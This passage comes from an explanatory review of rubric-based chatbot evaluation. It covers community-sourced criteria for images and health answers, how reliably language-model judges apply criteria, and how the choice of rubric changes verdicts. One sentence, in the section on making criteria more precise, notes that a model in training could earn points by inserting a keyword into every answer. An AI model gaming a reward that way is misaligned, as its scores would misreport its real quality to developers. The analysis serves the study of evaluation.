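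| Kasavu saree | Kerala | Off-white with a woven gold border; cotton |
| Chundan Vallam, a racing boat | Kerala | Long and narrow; one paddle for each oarsman |

The online workshops took place between December 2024 and April 2025. Each blind participant brought a partner, usually sighted, and the facilitator read out a prepared description of each image. The pair then decided whether a media company could show the image to the public. In India, groups of four or five people rated 16 images of one object for an imaginary tourism advertisement and then discussed their disagreements. Participants in all three communities also said which features mattered most.

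Johnson and colleagues turned these discussions into 48 yes-or-no criteria, with 5 to 10 for each object. An image must meet every criterion to count as appropriate, so, unlike in the Crohn's rubric, meeting other criteria cannot make up for failing one.

Most of the criteria reflect two concerns. One is whether the object would work. Nobody can read braille by touch from a flat screen, and a mridangam is tuned with its straps. The other is whether someone could mistake the object for something else. Blind participants objected to canes that looked like walking sticks, which are used mostly by sighted people. A participant from Kerala said of the saree, "if it's not white with a gold border, then it's just a saree".

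GPT-4o also wrote a rubric for each object. Its rubric for the notetaker required a screen for visual feedback, which is no use to a blind person. Its rubric for the cane required a red band, although red tape often signals that the user is deaf as well as blind. Its rubric for the drum omitted the black membrane, which is necessary for the instrument's tone. Its saree rubric was much better and overlapped substantially with the community's.

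This comparison used one rubric per object from a model released in 2024, and a newer model's rubric may well describe a mridangam accurately. Johnson and colleagues reply that communities would still have to say which accurate depiction they prefer. Their example is the notetaker, which can have either a braille or a QWERTY keyboard. Blind participants consistently preferred to see braille, but the finished rubric accepts both, so their preference does not affect the score.

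The researchers checked the rubrics against the participants' own verdicts on the workshop images. The two matched for more than 80% of images, but the rubrics came from those same discussions, so this is weaker support than it seems. Agreement was 88% for the mridangam, but the rubric rejected all 16 images, and most participants had rejected 14 of them. The rubrics were stricter than the participants for all four Indian objects, partly because the researchers counted "needs improvement" as acceptance. An all-or-nothing rubric also rejects an image for a single fault that people might forgive.

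### How well a judge applied the community criteria

Johnson and colleagues then generated 50 new images of each object with five image models. The researcher who led the work on each rubric applied it by hand, and GPT-4o applied it as a judge, with results averaged over five runs. The last column, calculated from the first, gives the agreement a judge would reach by rejecting every image.

| Object | Researcher: appropriate | Judge: appropriate | Agreement | Agreement if the judge rejected everything |
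|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guide cane | 40% | 44% | 84% | 60% |
| Braille notetaker | 8% | 20% | 82% | 92% |
| Pallanguzhi | 18% | 12% | 78% | 82% |
| Mridangam | 10% | 21% | 84% | 90% |
| Kasavu saree | 12% | 21% | 88% | 88% |
| Chundan Vallam | 0% | 17% | 83% | 100% |

The judge agreed with the researcher on 78% to 88% of the images, but the guide cane was the only object on which it did better than a program that rejects every image. It was too lenient on five of the six objects and too strict on the sixth, Pallanguzhi, where it accepted only 22% of the images that the researcher had accepted.

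Agreement was above 80% for 44% of the individual criteria and below 50% for five of them. The table includes those five.

| Criterion | Researcher: met | Judge: met | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cane has white sections | 100% | 98% | 98% |
| Drum lies on its side | 36% | 40% | 88% |
| Drum has black membranes on both heads | 20% | 67% | 53% |
| Drumheads are goat, cow or buffalo skin | 26% | 74% | 46% |
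| Drum's body has no detailed patterns | 34% | 86% | 44% |
| Boat's stern is a straight tip, angled slightly up | 2% | 59% | 43% |
| Braille dots form valid cells | 10% | 66% | 39% |
| Leather straps run along the drum | 32% | 88% | 39% |

The judge could detect color but often approved unreadable braille. Participants had considered many of the criteria it got wrong highly important. The final verdicts hide these errors because an image that fails several criteria is still rejected if the judge detects only one of the failures. As image models make fewer mistakes per image, the failures the judge misses will change more of the verdicts, unless judges improve too. The judge, GPT-4o, is an old model, and the researchers did not try to tune its instructions.

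Some of the problems come from how the criteria are worded. A colleague who had not worked with the participants applied the same rubrics, and the two people's final labels for the guide cane matched only 64% of the time. They agreed on whether a saree had "heavy embellishments" for just 58% of images. Participants had accepted a decorated border and objected to decoration elsewhere, but the criterion didn't mention the border, and the colleague took it to rule out all decoration. A cognitive interview, in which someone explains aloud what they think a criterion means, could have revealed this misunderstanding. It might also have raised the question of how to tell from a picture that a drumhead is goatskin.

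### Samiksha and what its rubric left out

*Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (Hamna, Bhat and colleagues, 2026) involved communities in more stages of an evaluation. The project, Samiksha, tests how chatbots answer health questions in Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam. It began with interviews at five Indian civil-society organizations that work on health, four of which had already deployed chatbots. The organizations described what people ask and what makes an answer good or bad, and two shared real questions from their chatbots.

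The researchers sorted this advice into eight topics, such as maternal health and care for older relatives, plus a catch-all. Fifteen paid data workers, all native speakers who regularly used chatbots, then wrote 810 questions. The questions included ones about a claim that papaya leaves help with dengue fever, how to control diabetes without tablets, and what to do when older women at home said to breastfeed a baby immediately after birth but hospital doctors prevented it. A benchmark built from medical examinations would be unlikely to include such questions, so the community contributed substantially to the choice of tasks.

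Its contribution to the rubric is harder to find. The organizations wanted answers to begin by asking for missing details, since people often leave them out. They also wanted accessible language, enough information without overwhelming the reader, a reassuring tone that does not give orders, and attention to the person's family and social circumstances. The researchers condensed all this into four criteria:

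- clarity and fluency
- helpfulness and relevance
- accuracy, as a general impression
- completeness and conciseness

A developer who had never spoken to a civil-society organization could easily have written these four criteria. None of them explicitly covers tone, family circumstances or asking for details. Hamna and colleagues explain that they were evaluating single answers, not conversations, and that non-experts had to apply the rubric. But a single answer can ask a question. Criterion C in the Crohn's rubric requires it, and dietitians in the study by Szymanski and colleagues wanted answers to do so.

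Twenty-three data workers, 12 of whom had also written questions, rated answers from three models: Qwen3, Sarvam-M and Llama 3.1. The language-model judges, GPT-4o and Sarvam-M, rated the same answers. People and judges broadly agreed on how the models ranked by average rating, with Qwen3 first and Llama last. On individual answers, the judges' scores correlated at only about 0.13 with people's and about 0.40 with each other's. The judges gave nearly every answer close to full marks, so there was little variation to correlate.

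When comparing answers in pairs, people preferred Qwen3, while GPT-4o preferred Sarvam-M. The difference may be partly due to their instructions. People chose by personal preference, with no guidance on what made an answer good, but the model judges' instructions listed several qualities, including safety.

The paper reports no ratings by clinicians, and nobody scored the same answers with a standard medical rubric. It therefore can't show whether consulting the organizations changed any verdict. The data workers said that accuracy was hard to assess, and Hamna and colleagues conclude that experts need a separate rubric for accuracy and safety. That seems right, because a layperson's trust in an answer about avoiding diabetes tablets is poor evidence that following it would be safe.

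### Caregivers' questions, researchers' criteria

A rubric can be about a group of people without taking its criteria from them. In *RubRIX*, Goel, Lee and colleagues (2026) present a rubric they call caregiver-centered, for chatbot answers to people who look after relatives with dementia. Its 29 yes-or-no questions cover five kinds of risk: missing signs of distress, bias and stigma, inaccurate information, uncritical agreement with harmful beliefs, and overconfidence.

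Researchers, not caregivers, wrote these criteria. They collected 87 posts from a Reddit forum on Alzheimer's disease, and clinicians on the team contributed another 65 queries. The team generated answers with language models, labeled their flaws, grouped the labels and related the groups to an existing theory of care ethics. Two clinicians reviewed the result. The paper says that the research involved no direct interaction with individuals, so no caregiver was asked what the 29 questions missed.

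The method has strengths, because the posts describe actual situations and the clinicians could recognize dangers that an exhausted caregiver might overlook. One caregiver mentioned in passing that their father had talked of killing himself, and GPT-4o-mini's answer covered pain medication and catheters but not the suicide risk. After revision with the rubric's feedback, the answer put that risk first.

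But the published examples also show where caregivers might disagree with the researchers. In one, a family was considering assisted living for a father who had late-stage dementia, lived alone and resisted the move. The first answer said they were right and should contact facilities and a lawyer. The revised answer, as abridged, called the situation complex and suggested professional guidance. The rubric treats the first answer's confidence as a risk, but someone who has already spent months on the decision might find the second less useful. Researchers can't learn from old posts which answer that person would prefer.

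Goel and colleagues report large improvements after one round of revision. For GPT-4o-mini, flagged risks in answers about dementia care fell by 97%, from roughly 1.3 per answer to almost none. But the same judge that flagged the risks also scored the revisions, so the figure mainly shows that the model could follow the rubric. Clinicians who compared 50 pairs of answers saw consistent but modest improvements.

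COSMIN would require a project to take its finished criteria back to the affected group and ask what was missing. None of the three AI projects describes doing this. Hamna and colleagues plan to have civil-society organizations review rubrics.

### Can a few people speak for a group?

All these samples were narrow. Johnson and colleagues recruited through their own networks and held the workshops in English, and nobody in the Indian groups was over 54. Samiksha's question writers were between 19 and 36, and 14 of the 15 had been to university, though some of their questions concerned elderly villagers. Results from such groups can't establish what most blind people, Keralites or rural patients want.

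Finding an omission takes much less than a representative sample, however. One patient who mentions undernourishment is enough to show that the rubric lacks it. If a share $p$ of a group would raise some concern, the chance that at least one of $n$ randomly chosen members does so is

$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

With ten participants, a concern that 20% of the people affected would raise has an 89% chance of coming up, and one that 5% would raise has a 40% chance. With four participants, as in some of the Indian workshops, the chances fall to 59% and 19%. These figures assume that participants are selected at random. If they all come from the same professional network, a concern particular to people outside it may never come up, however many participants there are. A developer with money for ten interviews should therefore choose people whose circumstances differ, such as someone newly diagnosed, someone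 with a narrowed bowel and someone who struggles to afford food.

This reply covers finding criteria but not weighting them. The developer needs to know how common a view is before deciding that affordability deserves 5 points and layout 1, or that an image is unacceptable to a whole community. Ten interviews cannot show that, but a survey based on them could.

### When people disagree, or want something unsafe

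Participants in the image study disagreed about a third of the workshop images. The share ranged from 13% for the racing boat to 63% for Pallanguzhi. The researchers left out highly contested criteria. They acknowledge that this can reproduce the dominant view within a community, since a feature that matters only to a minority is likely to be contested.

Disagreement among the people affected is no reason to consult only experts, because experts disagree too, as the two oncology fellows did over treatment questions. Disagreement often shows that a criterion needs a condition. Participants split over red tape on canes, which marks the cane of a deafblind person, so a criterion could allow it when the picture is supposed to show such a cane. The organizations in Samiksha reported that community health workers wanted short answers, while patients and caregivers wanted longer, more reassuring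 ones. The evaluator could write a version of the criterion for each group and report the scores separately. Even where people simply have different tastes, separate scores represent their views more accurately than an average that matches nobody's.

Conflicts between what people prefer and what is safe for them are harder to resolve. One organization in Samiksha saw value in a reassuring answer that might be slightly too optimistic, such as saying that medication will help while directing the person to a nearby clinic. Another prioritized complete facts. A frightened patient may well prefer the reassuring answer and be worse off for it if the medication fails and they wait too long to return.

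The best approach is to let patients decide what they need to understand, what they can afford and which tone they can bear, and to let clinicians decide whether a medical claim is true.

The division is imperfect because patients also know things about safety that clinicians may not. One of Samiksha's sample questions comes from a woman who cannot speak freely to her gynecologist because the doctor tells her mother everything. An answer that sends her back to that doctor would satisfy a criterion like B in the Crohn's rubric, "advises seeing a clinician", but might lead her to avoid care altogether.

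### Time and money

The image study needed 27 participants and several months to produce rubrics for six objects. Johnson and colleagues accept that a company serving thousands of communities could not repeat this for everything its models might generate.

Payments to participants need not be the main expense, because recruiting, training, interviewing and analysis take a lot of staff time. At Samiksha's rate of 10 rupees a question, all 810 questions cost 8,100 rupees, less than $100. The civil-society organizations received nothing, although Hamna and colleagues intend to compensate them as the project grows. Such costs are low partly because the work is unpaid or poorly paid, and a developer who relies on people's knowledge should budget more.

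Johnson and colleagues propose that a few community members first check a rubric written by a model, and that the developer hold full workshops only if they find serious faults. A blind reader would have rejected the notetaker's screen within minutes, while the saree rubric needed little more than a correction about silk. As with expert panels, reviewers should write their own requirements before reading the model's, because examples influence what people write. In Samiksha, a sample question about snakebite led to several new ones about rat bites.

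The Digital Medicine Society's *Regulatory spotlight* quotes the FDA encouraging companies to collaborate on new measures "to maximize the returns on the efforts made by patients". Chatbot developers could likewise share what they learn from interviews about Crohn's disease. The criteria would still need checking for each country and kind of user, but every developer would start from a list that already included undernourishment.

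## Whether the judge applies the criteria it is given

A panel's approval of a rubric's criteria supports the scores only if the judge applies those criteria as intended. Criterion C, for example, requires an answer to ask the woman about her medication. If the judge passes any answer that mentions medication, the scores measure something the panel did not approve.

Psychometricians call evidence about whether a judge applies its criteria response-process evidence, and the *Standards* list it alongside test content as a source of validity evidence. For a multiple-choice test, it concerns how candidates reach their answers, for example by reasoning or by spotting a clue in the wording. For essays, it also concerns whether graders use the intended criteria or respond to something else, such as handwriting. Researchers can ask graders to think aloud, or change one feature of an essay and see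 whether the grade changes. A language-model judge can also write out its reasons, but those may not be what produced the verdict, so experiments that change the answer being judged or the criterion are more informative.

### Predicting verdicts without seeing the answer

Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested how well a judge's verdicts could be predicted from the criteria alone. The judge, a small open model called Qwen2.5-7B, decided whether answers from four other small models met HealthBench's physician-written criteria. The researchers then trained a classifier to predict the judge's verdicts from the wording of the criteria, without showing it any questions or answers. They used about 43,000 criteria and held back a fifth for testing.

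The classifier's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on passes and its accuracy on failures, was 80% to 88%, depending on which model had written the answers. Plain accuracy is a poor measure here because always predicting the more common verdict would have been right 78% to 89% of the time. That strategy has a balanced accuracy of 50%. The classifier also did better than chance on ResearchRubrics, a collection of research questions with a rubric for each.

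Bagaria and colleagues conclude that benchmarks should try to eliminate such clues. But the clues would remain even with a perfect judge, because some criteria are harder to meet than others. Suppose 95 of 100 answers to the woman's question advise seeing a clinician and only 5 warn about undernourishment. Anyone who knows this can predict "pass" for the first criterion and "fail" for the second without reading an answer, and be right 95% of the time.

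The difficulty of the criteria probably explains much of the result. The judge tended to mark longer criteria as unmet, and these usually require more. HealthBench also has criteria that describe bad behavior, such as rambling, which most answers rightly don't meet. Long or repetitive answers were among the main topics of the criteria the judge marked as unmet. A developer who removed every predictable criterion would lose the one that checks for a warning nearly all answers omit, and that criterion may be the most useful in the rubric.

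A better test would be whether a classifier could predict, from a criterion's wording alone, where the judge would disagree with a physician. If it could, difficulty would be a much less likely explanation.

### Reversing the answer and the criterion

Bagaria and colleagues ran two further experiments to get around the problem of difficulty. In the first, Mistral-7B, another small model, wrote two answers for each of 500 HealthBench criteria, one to meet the criterion and one to violate it. The researchers inspected the pairs by hand, and Qwen2.5-7B judged both answers in the 493 valid pairs.

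| Answers the judge passed | Pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Only the one written to meet the criterion | 186 | 37.7% |
| Only the one written to violate it | 88 | 17.8% |
| Both | 107 | 21.7% |
| Neither | 112 | 22.7% |

Coin tosses would put about 25% of pairs in each row. The judge gets a pair right only if both verdicts are correct, so 37.7% is lower than its accuracy on individual verdicts. It passed 293 of the answers written to meet the criterion and failed 298 of those written to violate it, so 60% of its verdicts were correct. That is still a poor result for a judge, although some of the errors may be Mistral's.

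The second experiment kept the answer and reversed the criterion. The judge changed its verdict for only 16.8% of 1,000 answers by Gemma, and for 32.2% of those by Llama. These figures look even worse, but they depend on how Mistral reversed the criteria. The exact opposite of criterion A is "does not name foods likely to worsen symptoms", so every answer meets exactly one of the two. If Mistral instead wrote "names foods unlikely to worsen symptoms", an answer that named no foods would fail both versions, and the judge would be right not to change its verdict.

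The detailed results suggest that this happened often. For Gemma's answers, the judge failed both versions in 824 cases and passed both in 8. If the two versions were exact opposites, a perfect judge would return "met" in half of its verdicts, but this one did so in 9%. The judge had passed 49% of the answers in the first experiment, so a general tendency to fail answers doesn't explain the result. It may have had trouble with negative wording, but many of the reversed criteria probably also asked for something the answer lacked. The 37.7% is therefore better evidence that the judge ignored changes it should have noticed.

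The paper says that the problem is not a limitation of model capacity. With a single 7-billion-parameter judge, it cannot show that.

### How stronger judges do

*RUBRICEVAL* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested many judges, including Qwen2.5-7B, on criteria for whether a chatbot had followed its instructions. On the easier part of the benchmark, Qwen2.5-7B had a balanced accuracy of 65%, close to its 60% in the answer-reversal experiment. The much larger Qwen3-235B reached 90%. Much of what Bagaria and colleagues found is therefore probably specific to small judges.

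Even the stronger judges GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored only about 56% on the harder part. Pan and colleagues chose these criteria because four models had disagreed about them, so the scores don't represent ordinary grading. Two other models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, were then used to determine the correct verdicts. o3 scored highest, at 85%, but its role in setting the verdicts gave it an advantage. Human annotators agreed with 85% of the benchmark's labels in a sample of 160.

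How a developer runs the judge also matters. The table gives GPT-4.1's balanced accuracy on a sample of the benchmark.

| | All criteria in one request | One criterion per request |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 63.4% | 75.5% |
| Reasons, then verdict | 70.4% | 82.2% |

The gain is probably somewhat exaggerated, because the benchmark's labels come from models that also considered one criterion at a time and gave reasons. But the changes also brought different judges' scores closer together. When GPT-4o, Qwen3-235B and GPT-5.1 graded the same set of answers with all the criteria in one request and no reasoning, their scores ranged from 55% to 80%. With separate requests and reasoning, they ranged from 62% to 74%. A developer who compares two chatbots using different judges could easily mistake that 12-point gap for a difference in quality.

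Another benchmark has better labels and newer judges. For *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) had people label 2,458 pairs of an output and a criterion. The outputs were research reports, averaging about 7,000 tokens (pieces of words), and records of AI agents working on code, averaging about 49,000. Two groups labeled every pair independently, agreed on 90.4%, and then resolved their differences.

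The best of 18 judges were about as accurate as people. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview reached a balanced accuracy of 94.7% on the research reports, against a human average of 94.5%. GPT-5.4 reached 89.4% on the coding records, against 90.5% for people. Newer models have since come out, so the worry that judges ignore the answer looks out of date for the best of them. It still applies to cheap judges such as Llama 3.1 8B, which scored 51.6% on the reports, barely better than chance.

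Small error rates on individual criteria add up across a rubric. If a judge were right on 94.7% of criteria and its errors were independent, it would get all ten verdicts in a ten-criterion rubric right only 58% of the time.

Peng and colleagues found two common kinds of error, both of which change the content of the rubric even though its wording stays the same. Sometimes a judge accepted partial evidence. For example, it might pass an answer on C even though the answer asks about the woman's symptoms but not her medication. At other times the judge added a requirement. It might fail an answer on A because the answer lists harmful foods without explaining why they are harmful.

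The three best-known judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, made mostly different mistakes. Their errors overlapped by only 16% on the reports and 21% on the coding records, so when two of them disagree, it is worth having a person check. Asking one judge the same question again helps less. Most of the improvement from repeated votes came within the first three to five, because repetition cannot correct a mistake that the judge makes every time.

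These scores apply to well-written criteria, because Peng and colleagues had removed about 6% of the original criteria as ambiguous or impossible to check, such as a demand for the "most up-to-date" information with no date attached. Their results therefore provide little evidence about how judges apply criteria that need interpretation.

### When a criterion leaves the content to the judge

A developer who added "The answer leaves out nothing important" to close every gap in the Crohn's rubric would leave the judge to decide what is important. The rubric would then cover undernourishment only if the judge checked for it, even though a panel would probably call the added criterion essential.

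DeLucia, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Verdict, Different Reasons*, tested how well judges apply their criteria to answers to medical questions. One of their two datasets, MedExpert, contains 540 answers about prenatal care or young adults' mental health. Clinicians had recorded what each answer left out and how harmful each omission was. An answer counted as incomplete if any omission was worse than mild. Llama 3.3 70B, OpenBioLLM 70B and GPT-5 Mini then scored the answers in several ways, including on a three-point scale of missing content and a five-point scale of potential harm.

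The study reports the area under the curve (AUC), which here is the chance that a judge scores a random complete answer above a random incomplete one. Guessing gives 0.50, and the judges' AUC on MedExpert ranged from 0.49 to 0.56. Clinicians would still have had to read at least 90% of all the answers to catch 90% of the incomplete ones, so the judges would have saved them almost no work.

On the other dataset, taken from HealthBench, the AUC was at most 0.66 with these scales. The labels there are weaker evidence of what clinicians think, because GPT-4.1 produced them by applying the physicians' criteria. Showing the judge graded examples did not solve the problem. For GPT-5 Mini on the five-point scale, examples raised the share of incomplete answers it caught from 68% to 84% but lowered the AUC from 0.66 to 0.62, so it was calling more answers incomplete without getting better at telling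 which ones were.

When a judge and a clinician both called an answer incomplete, they fully agreed on what was missing only 24.6% of the time. In one case, the clinician wanted a warning to avoid weights that could drop on the abdomen during pregnancy, while the judge wanted warnings about conditions such as preeclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure. An ordinary agreement rate would count this case as agreement. A developer who used the judge's explanation to improve the chatbot would add a warning about preeclampsia but still leave out the one about weights.

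The judge was not necessarily wrong, because an answer can omit both. Clinicians can also differ about what is missing, as the two oncology fellows did when they wrote their rubrics. But between 50% and 81% of the judges' false alarms, depending on the setup, concerned nonessential gaps, and most of the incomplete answers they passed had omissions that they did not detect at all. The judges and clinicians apparently applied different standards of completeness.

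Breaking completeness into specific criteria helps only if those criteria are the right ones. DeLucia and colleagues also had the models write a checklist for each MedExpert question, using rubrics for similar HealthBench questions as examples. The AUC was 0.50 or 0.51 for all three judges. The AUC on HealthBench, using checklists written by physicians, was 0.85 to 0.93, but those figures mean little because GPT-4.1 had used the same checklists to create the labels.

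### Cultural criteria and native speakers

A criterion can also be specific about its subject and still depend on knowledge it doesn't state. In *Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge* (Abdoli, Al-Sumaidaee and colleagues, 2026), native speakers of Egyptian and Iraqi Arabic wrote 103 questions with rubrics and graded 302 answers from three models. Five language-model judges then applied the same rubrics.

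One question asks what Iraqis call the 25,000 and 10,000 dinar banknotes, which are named for their colors, red and green. The criterion for each name is explicit because it gives the correct word, so the judge only has to find it. Another criterion, which requires "authentic Iraqi dialect and natural phrasing", is implicit because the judge has to know how Iraqis talk.

All five judges differed more from the native speakers on cultural questions than on linguistic ones. GPT-5.4, the most accurate, differed by an average of 12.2 percentage points on cultural questions and 8.2 on linguistic ones. For Grok 4.3, the figures were 15.4 and 10.6. Abdoli and colleagues attribute this to implicit criteria, which is plausible, but they leave a direct comparison of implicit and explicit criteria to future work. Each answer also had only one human grader, so part of the gap may exist because native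 speakers disagree more about culture than about grammar.

Four of the five judges were too lenient on average, partly because of the study's design. The experts wrote the penalties after reading each answer and listed only errors that it contained. A judge could therefore apply every penalty correctly by always answering "error present", and any mistake on a penalty raised the score. Grading a new answer would be harder, since nobody would have listed its errors for the judge.

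### Words with more than one meaning

Some criteria have no single correct reading, whereas native speakers may at least agree on what sounds natural. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) uses the term "ambiguity collapse" for cases where a model settles on one of a word's several legitimate interpretations without the debate people would normally have about it.

The words in a criterion can be ambiguous or vague. "Harmful" is ambiguous because it can refer to physical, emotional or reputational harm. "Tall" is vague because it has one meaning but no exact height where it starts to apply. A criterion that asks whether a food is "likely" to "worsen symptoms" has both problems. "Worsen symptoms" might mean causing discomfort or aggravating inflammation, and "likely" has no clear boundary. A developer can fix the ambiguity with a definition, but some foods will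 still be borderline, and a judge that has to answer yes or no will decide those cases itself.

One example is a rubric that OpenAI proposed for detecting political bias in ChatGPT. It relies on terms such as "objectivity" and "legitimate viewpoints", which people from different political traditions understand differently. The score therefore partly reflects how the judge interprets those terms, even though it looks like a measurement.

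Gur-Arieh and colleagues argue that agreement between judges would not remove the problem. They discuss an experiment in which several models applied Anthropic's written principles for its AI systems and often reached different verdicts. The experimenters proposed making the rules more precise until the models agreed. Gur-Arieh and colleagues reply that some of the disagreement reflects reasonable moral differences, and that judges who all chose the same reading would create a false impression of consensus.

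The paper makes a conceptual argument and does not measure how often this happens in grading. People also have to interpret vague rules, and a developer often needs a single verdict. But the people who write the rubric should choose the interpretation, because they can explain their choice to the patients and clinicians it affects.

### What a more precise criterion can lose

Rewriting a criterion until the judge applies it consistently can narrow what the criterion measures. In the invented example, the developer wants answers to warn the woman against restricting her diet so much that she becomes undernourished. The judge applies this criterion inconsistently, so the developer changes it to "uses the word 'malnutrition' or 'undernourished'".

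Suppose 40 of 100 answers give the warning. With the original wording, the judge classifies 80% of the answers in each group correctly, so it passes 32 of the 40 and fails 48 of the other 60. With the new wording, it makes no mistakes in applying the criterion, but only 20 of the 40 answers that give the warning use either word, and 10 of the other answers mention one in passing.

| Criterion | Judge follows the wording | Verdict matches what the developer wanted |
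|---|---|---|
| Original | 80% | 80% |
| Keyword version | 100% | 70% |

A developer who checked only whether the judge followed the rubric would prefer the worse criterion. The effect could be larger in training, because a model could earn the points by adding the word to every answer.

Education researchers have argued about the same conflict in grading essays. According to *Assessment criteria in a large-scale writing test*, Charney held that rating has to be quick and superficial to be reliable, and that more thoughtful reading would reduce agreement, but Huot found evidence in 1993 that this is not necessarily so. According to *SoK*, yes-or-no criteria produce higher agreement than finer scales, partly because they discard information. A judge that only has to decide whether an answer warns about undernourishment will be more consistent than one that rates the warning from 1 to 5, but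 it will give a vague half-sentence the same score as a clear explanation.

Not every clarification has this drawback. Splitting C into two criteria, one for asking about symptoms and one for asking about medication, would lose nothing. An exception for the border would have brought the saree rubric's criterion on "heavy embellishments" closer to what the participants meant. For the warning, the developer could keep the original sentence and add examples of answers that should pass and answers that should fail, including one that should pass but uses neither keyword.

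Stricter instructions are less dependable, because an instruction that corrects a lenient judge can make another one too strict. When Peng and colleagues told judges to require explicit and complete evidence, balanced accuracy on the coding records rose by 11.8 points for Qwen3.5-27B but fell by 9.2 for Kimi K2.6.

A developer can find criteria that need work by having the judge apply several paraphrases of each one. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe a content-moderation process that does this with a policy and sends a case back to the people who wrote the policy when the verdicts differ. For example, an answer that says coffee bothers some people with Crohn's disease might pass one paraphrase of criterion A and fail another. The rubric's writers would then have to decide whether such a tentative statement is enough to meet the criterion. The method won't detect a misinterpretation that persists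 across every paraphrase.

*SoK* also recommends testing a judge on altered versions of a real answer, after deciding how each change should affect the score. The developer could take an answer that warns about undernourishment and make three versions: one that deletes the warning, one that expresses it without the usual terms, and one that says the woman need not worry about becoming undernourished. Only the second should pass. If the judge gets one wrong, a person should apply the criterion exactly as written. If the person reaches the same wrong verdict, as they would on the last two versions with the keyword criterion, the developer needs to fix the criterion rather than the judge.

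## How the choice of rubric changes the verdict

A new rubric can reverse a verdict even when the question, the answers and the judge stay the same. On the original Crohn's rubric, the tidy answer beats the plain one 18 to 12. Suppose a dietitian drops the criterion on headings (E), raises the one on asking about symptoms and medication (C) from 2 points to 5, and adds a 5-point criterion for warning about unintended weight loss (F). Only the plain answer gives that warning.

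| Criterion | Original points | Revised points | Tidy answer | Plain answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: harmful foods | 5 | 5 | Met | Met |
| B: clinician | 5 | 5 | Met | Met |
| C: symptoms and medication | 2 | 5 | Not met | Met |
| D: sample meals | 4 | 4 | Met | Not met |
| E: headings | 4 | none | Met | Not met |
| F: weight loss | none | 5 | Not met | Met |
| **Score** | | | 18/20, then 14/24 | 12/20, then 20/24 |

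The plain answer now wins by 20 points to 14. The tidy answer's lead, in which criteria that both answers meet cancel out, is

$$\text{lead} = \sum_i w_i \left(v_i^{\text{tidy}} - v_i^{\text{plain}}\right)$$

The lead was 4 + 4 − 2 = 6 points and is now 4 − 5 − 5 = −6. Dropping E reduces the lead by 4 points, raising C by 3 and adding F by 5. No single edit reverses the order, but any two together do. A developer who tried the edits one at a time would wrongly conclude that they don't affect the verdict.

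### The same judges with three kinds of rubric

*RubricBench* measures how often this happens on 1,147 questions, each with two answers and a label for the one people preferred. The questions come from existing datasets and cover chat, coding, science and mathematics, instruction following, and safety. Two annotators independently wrote yes-or-no criteria for each question without seeing the answers, and a senior reviewer kept the criteria they agreed on, usually four to six. Seven judges then chose between the answers with no rubric, with a rubric they wrote themselves, and with the human rubric. The table shows how often each judge picked the preferred answer. The gap is the human-rubric figure minus the own-rubric figure.

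| Judge | Human rubric | Own rubric | Gap in points | No rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 85.3% | 58.0% | 27.3 | 56.4% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 84.9% | 57.8% | 27.1 | 38.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 84.7% | 56.4% | 28.3 | 52.0% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 84.2% | 59.3% | 24.9 | 56.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 82.9% | 54.6% | 28.3 | 51.5% |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 82.5% | 60.4% | 22.1 | 57.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 73.4% | 46.7% | 26.7 | 40.2% |

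The weakest judge did better with human rubrics than the strongest did with its own. Replacing DeepSeek's own rubrics with human ones must have changed at least 27% of its verdicts, and probably more, since some changes would have been for the worse.

In one example, a user asks what the savings will be on 120,000 over 30 years but gives no interest rate. The human rubric requires the answer to ask for the rate. The model's rubric checks only the arithmetic, so it favored an answer that assumed 3% over one that asked. The models in the study by Szymanski and colleagues also wrote no criteria on follow-up questions.

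Two human annotators also did badly with the generated rubrics. They and Gemini each used both kinds of rubric on a random sample of 100 of the pairs.

| Who applied the rubric | Human rubric | Gemini's rubric |
|---|---|---|
| People | 92% | 61% |
| Gemini | 83% | 54% |

Changing the rubric moved accuracy by about 30 points, while changing the grader moved it by 7 to 9. With only 100 pairs, the margin of error on each figure is up to 10 points, so the effect of the rubric is clear but that of the grader is less certain.

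The generated rubrics missed much of what the human rubrics contained. The table compares five methods of generating rubrics, using the human criteria as the reference.

| Method | Criteria per rubric | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| CheckEval | 14.6 | 53.8% | 31.3% |
| OpenRubric | 15.4 | 47.5% | 27.4% |
| Auto-Rubric | 13.2 | 40.4% | 23.8% |
| RocketEval | 4.4 | 35.4% | 45.9% |
| TICK | 6.3 | 26.3% | 25.9% |

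CheckEval had the highest recall, perhaps because it starts from broad, human-written criteria. A language model matched the criteria and agreed with human annotators on 79% of a sample of 200.

Omissions seem to be only part of the problem. Gemini-3-Flash reached 75.4% with only two randomly chosen human criteria per question. An OpenRubric rubric recovers about half the human criteria, or two to three per question, but adds about eleven others. Gemini reached only 58% with these rubrics. The extra criteria may be outweighing the useful ones, or the recovered criteria may have been the easy ones that both answers met, as Skalnes and colleagues found with HealthBench.

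### How much of the gap comes from the benchmark

*RubricBench* uses pairs that tend to mislead judges. Some pairs qualified because the worse answer was at least 1.5 times as long as the better one, had superior formatting, or sounded more confident. Others qualified because the question had several requirements or because judges reasoned badly about the answers. This selection explains why two judges without a rubric did worse than chance. It also means the 27-point estimate applies to hard cases, not everyday grading.

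In *Support Vector Rubrics*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-OSS-120B as a judge on RubricBench and three ordinary benchmarks. With no rubric, it picked the preferred answer 55.2% of the time on RubricBench and an average of 87.0% of the time on the ordinary benchmarks. When it wrote its own rubrics, its average on the ordinary benchmarks fell to 78.5%. Sun and colleagues had no human rubrics for those benchmarks, but such rubrics could have raised that average by at most 21.5 points, which is less than the 24.1-point gap they measured between the judge's own rubrics and human ones on RubricBench.

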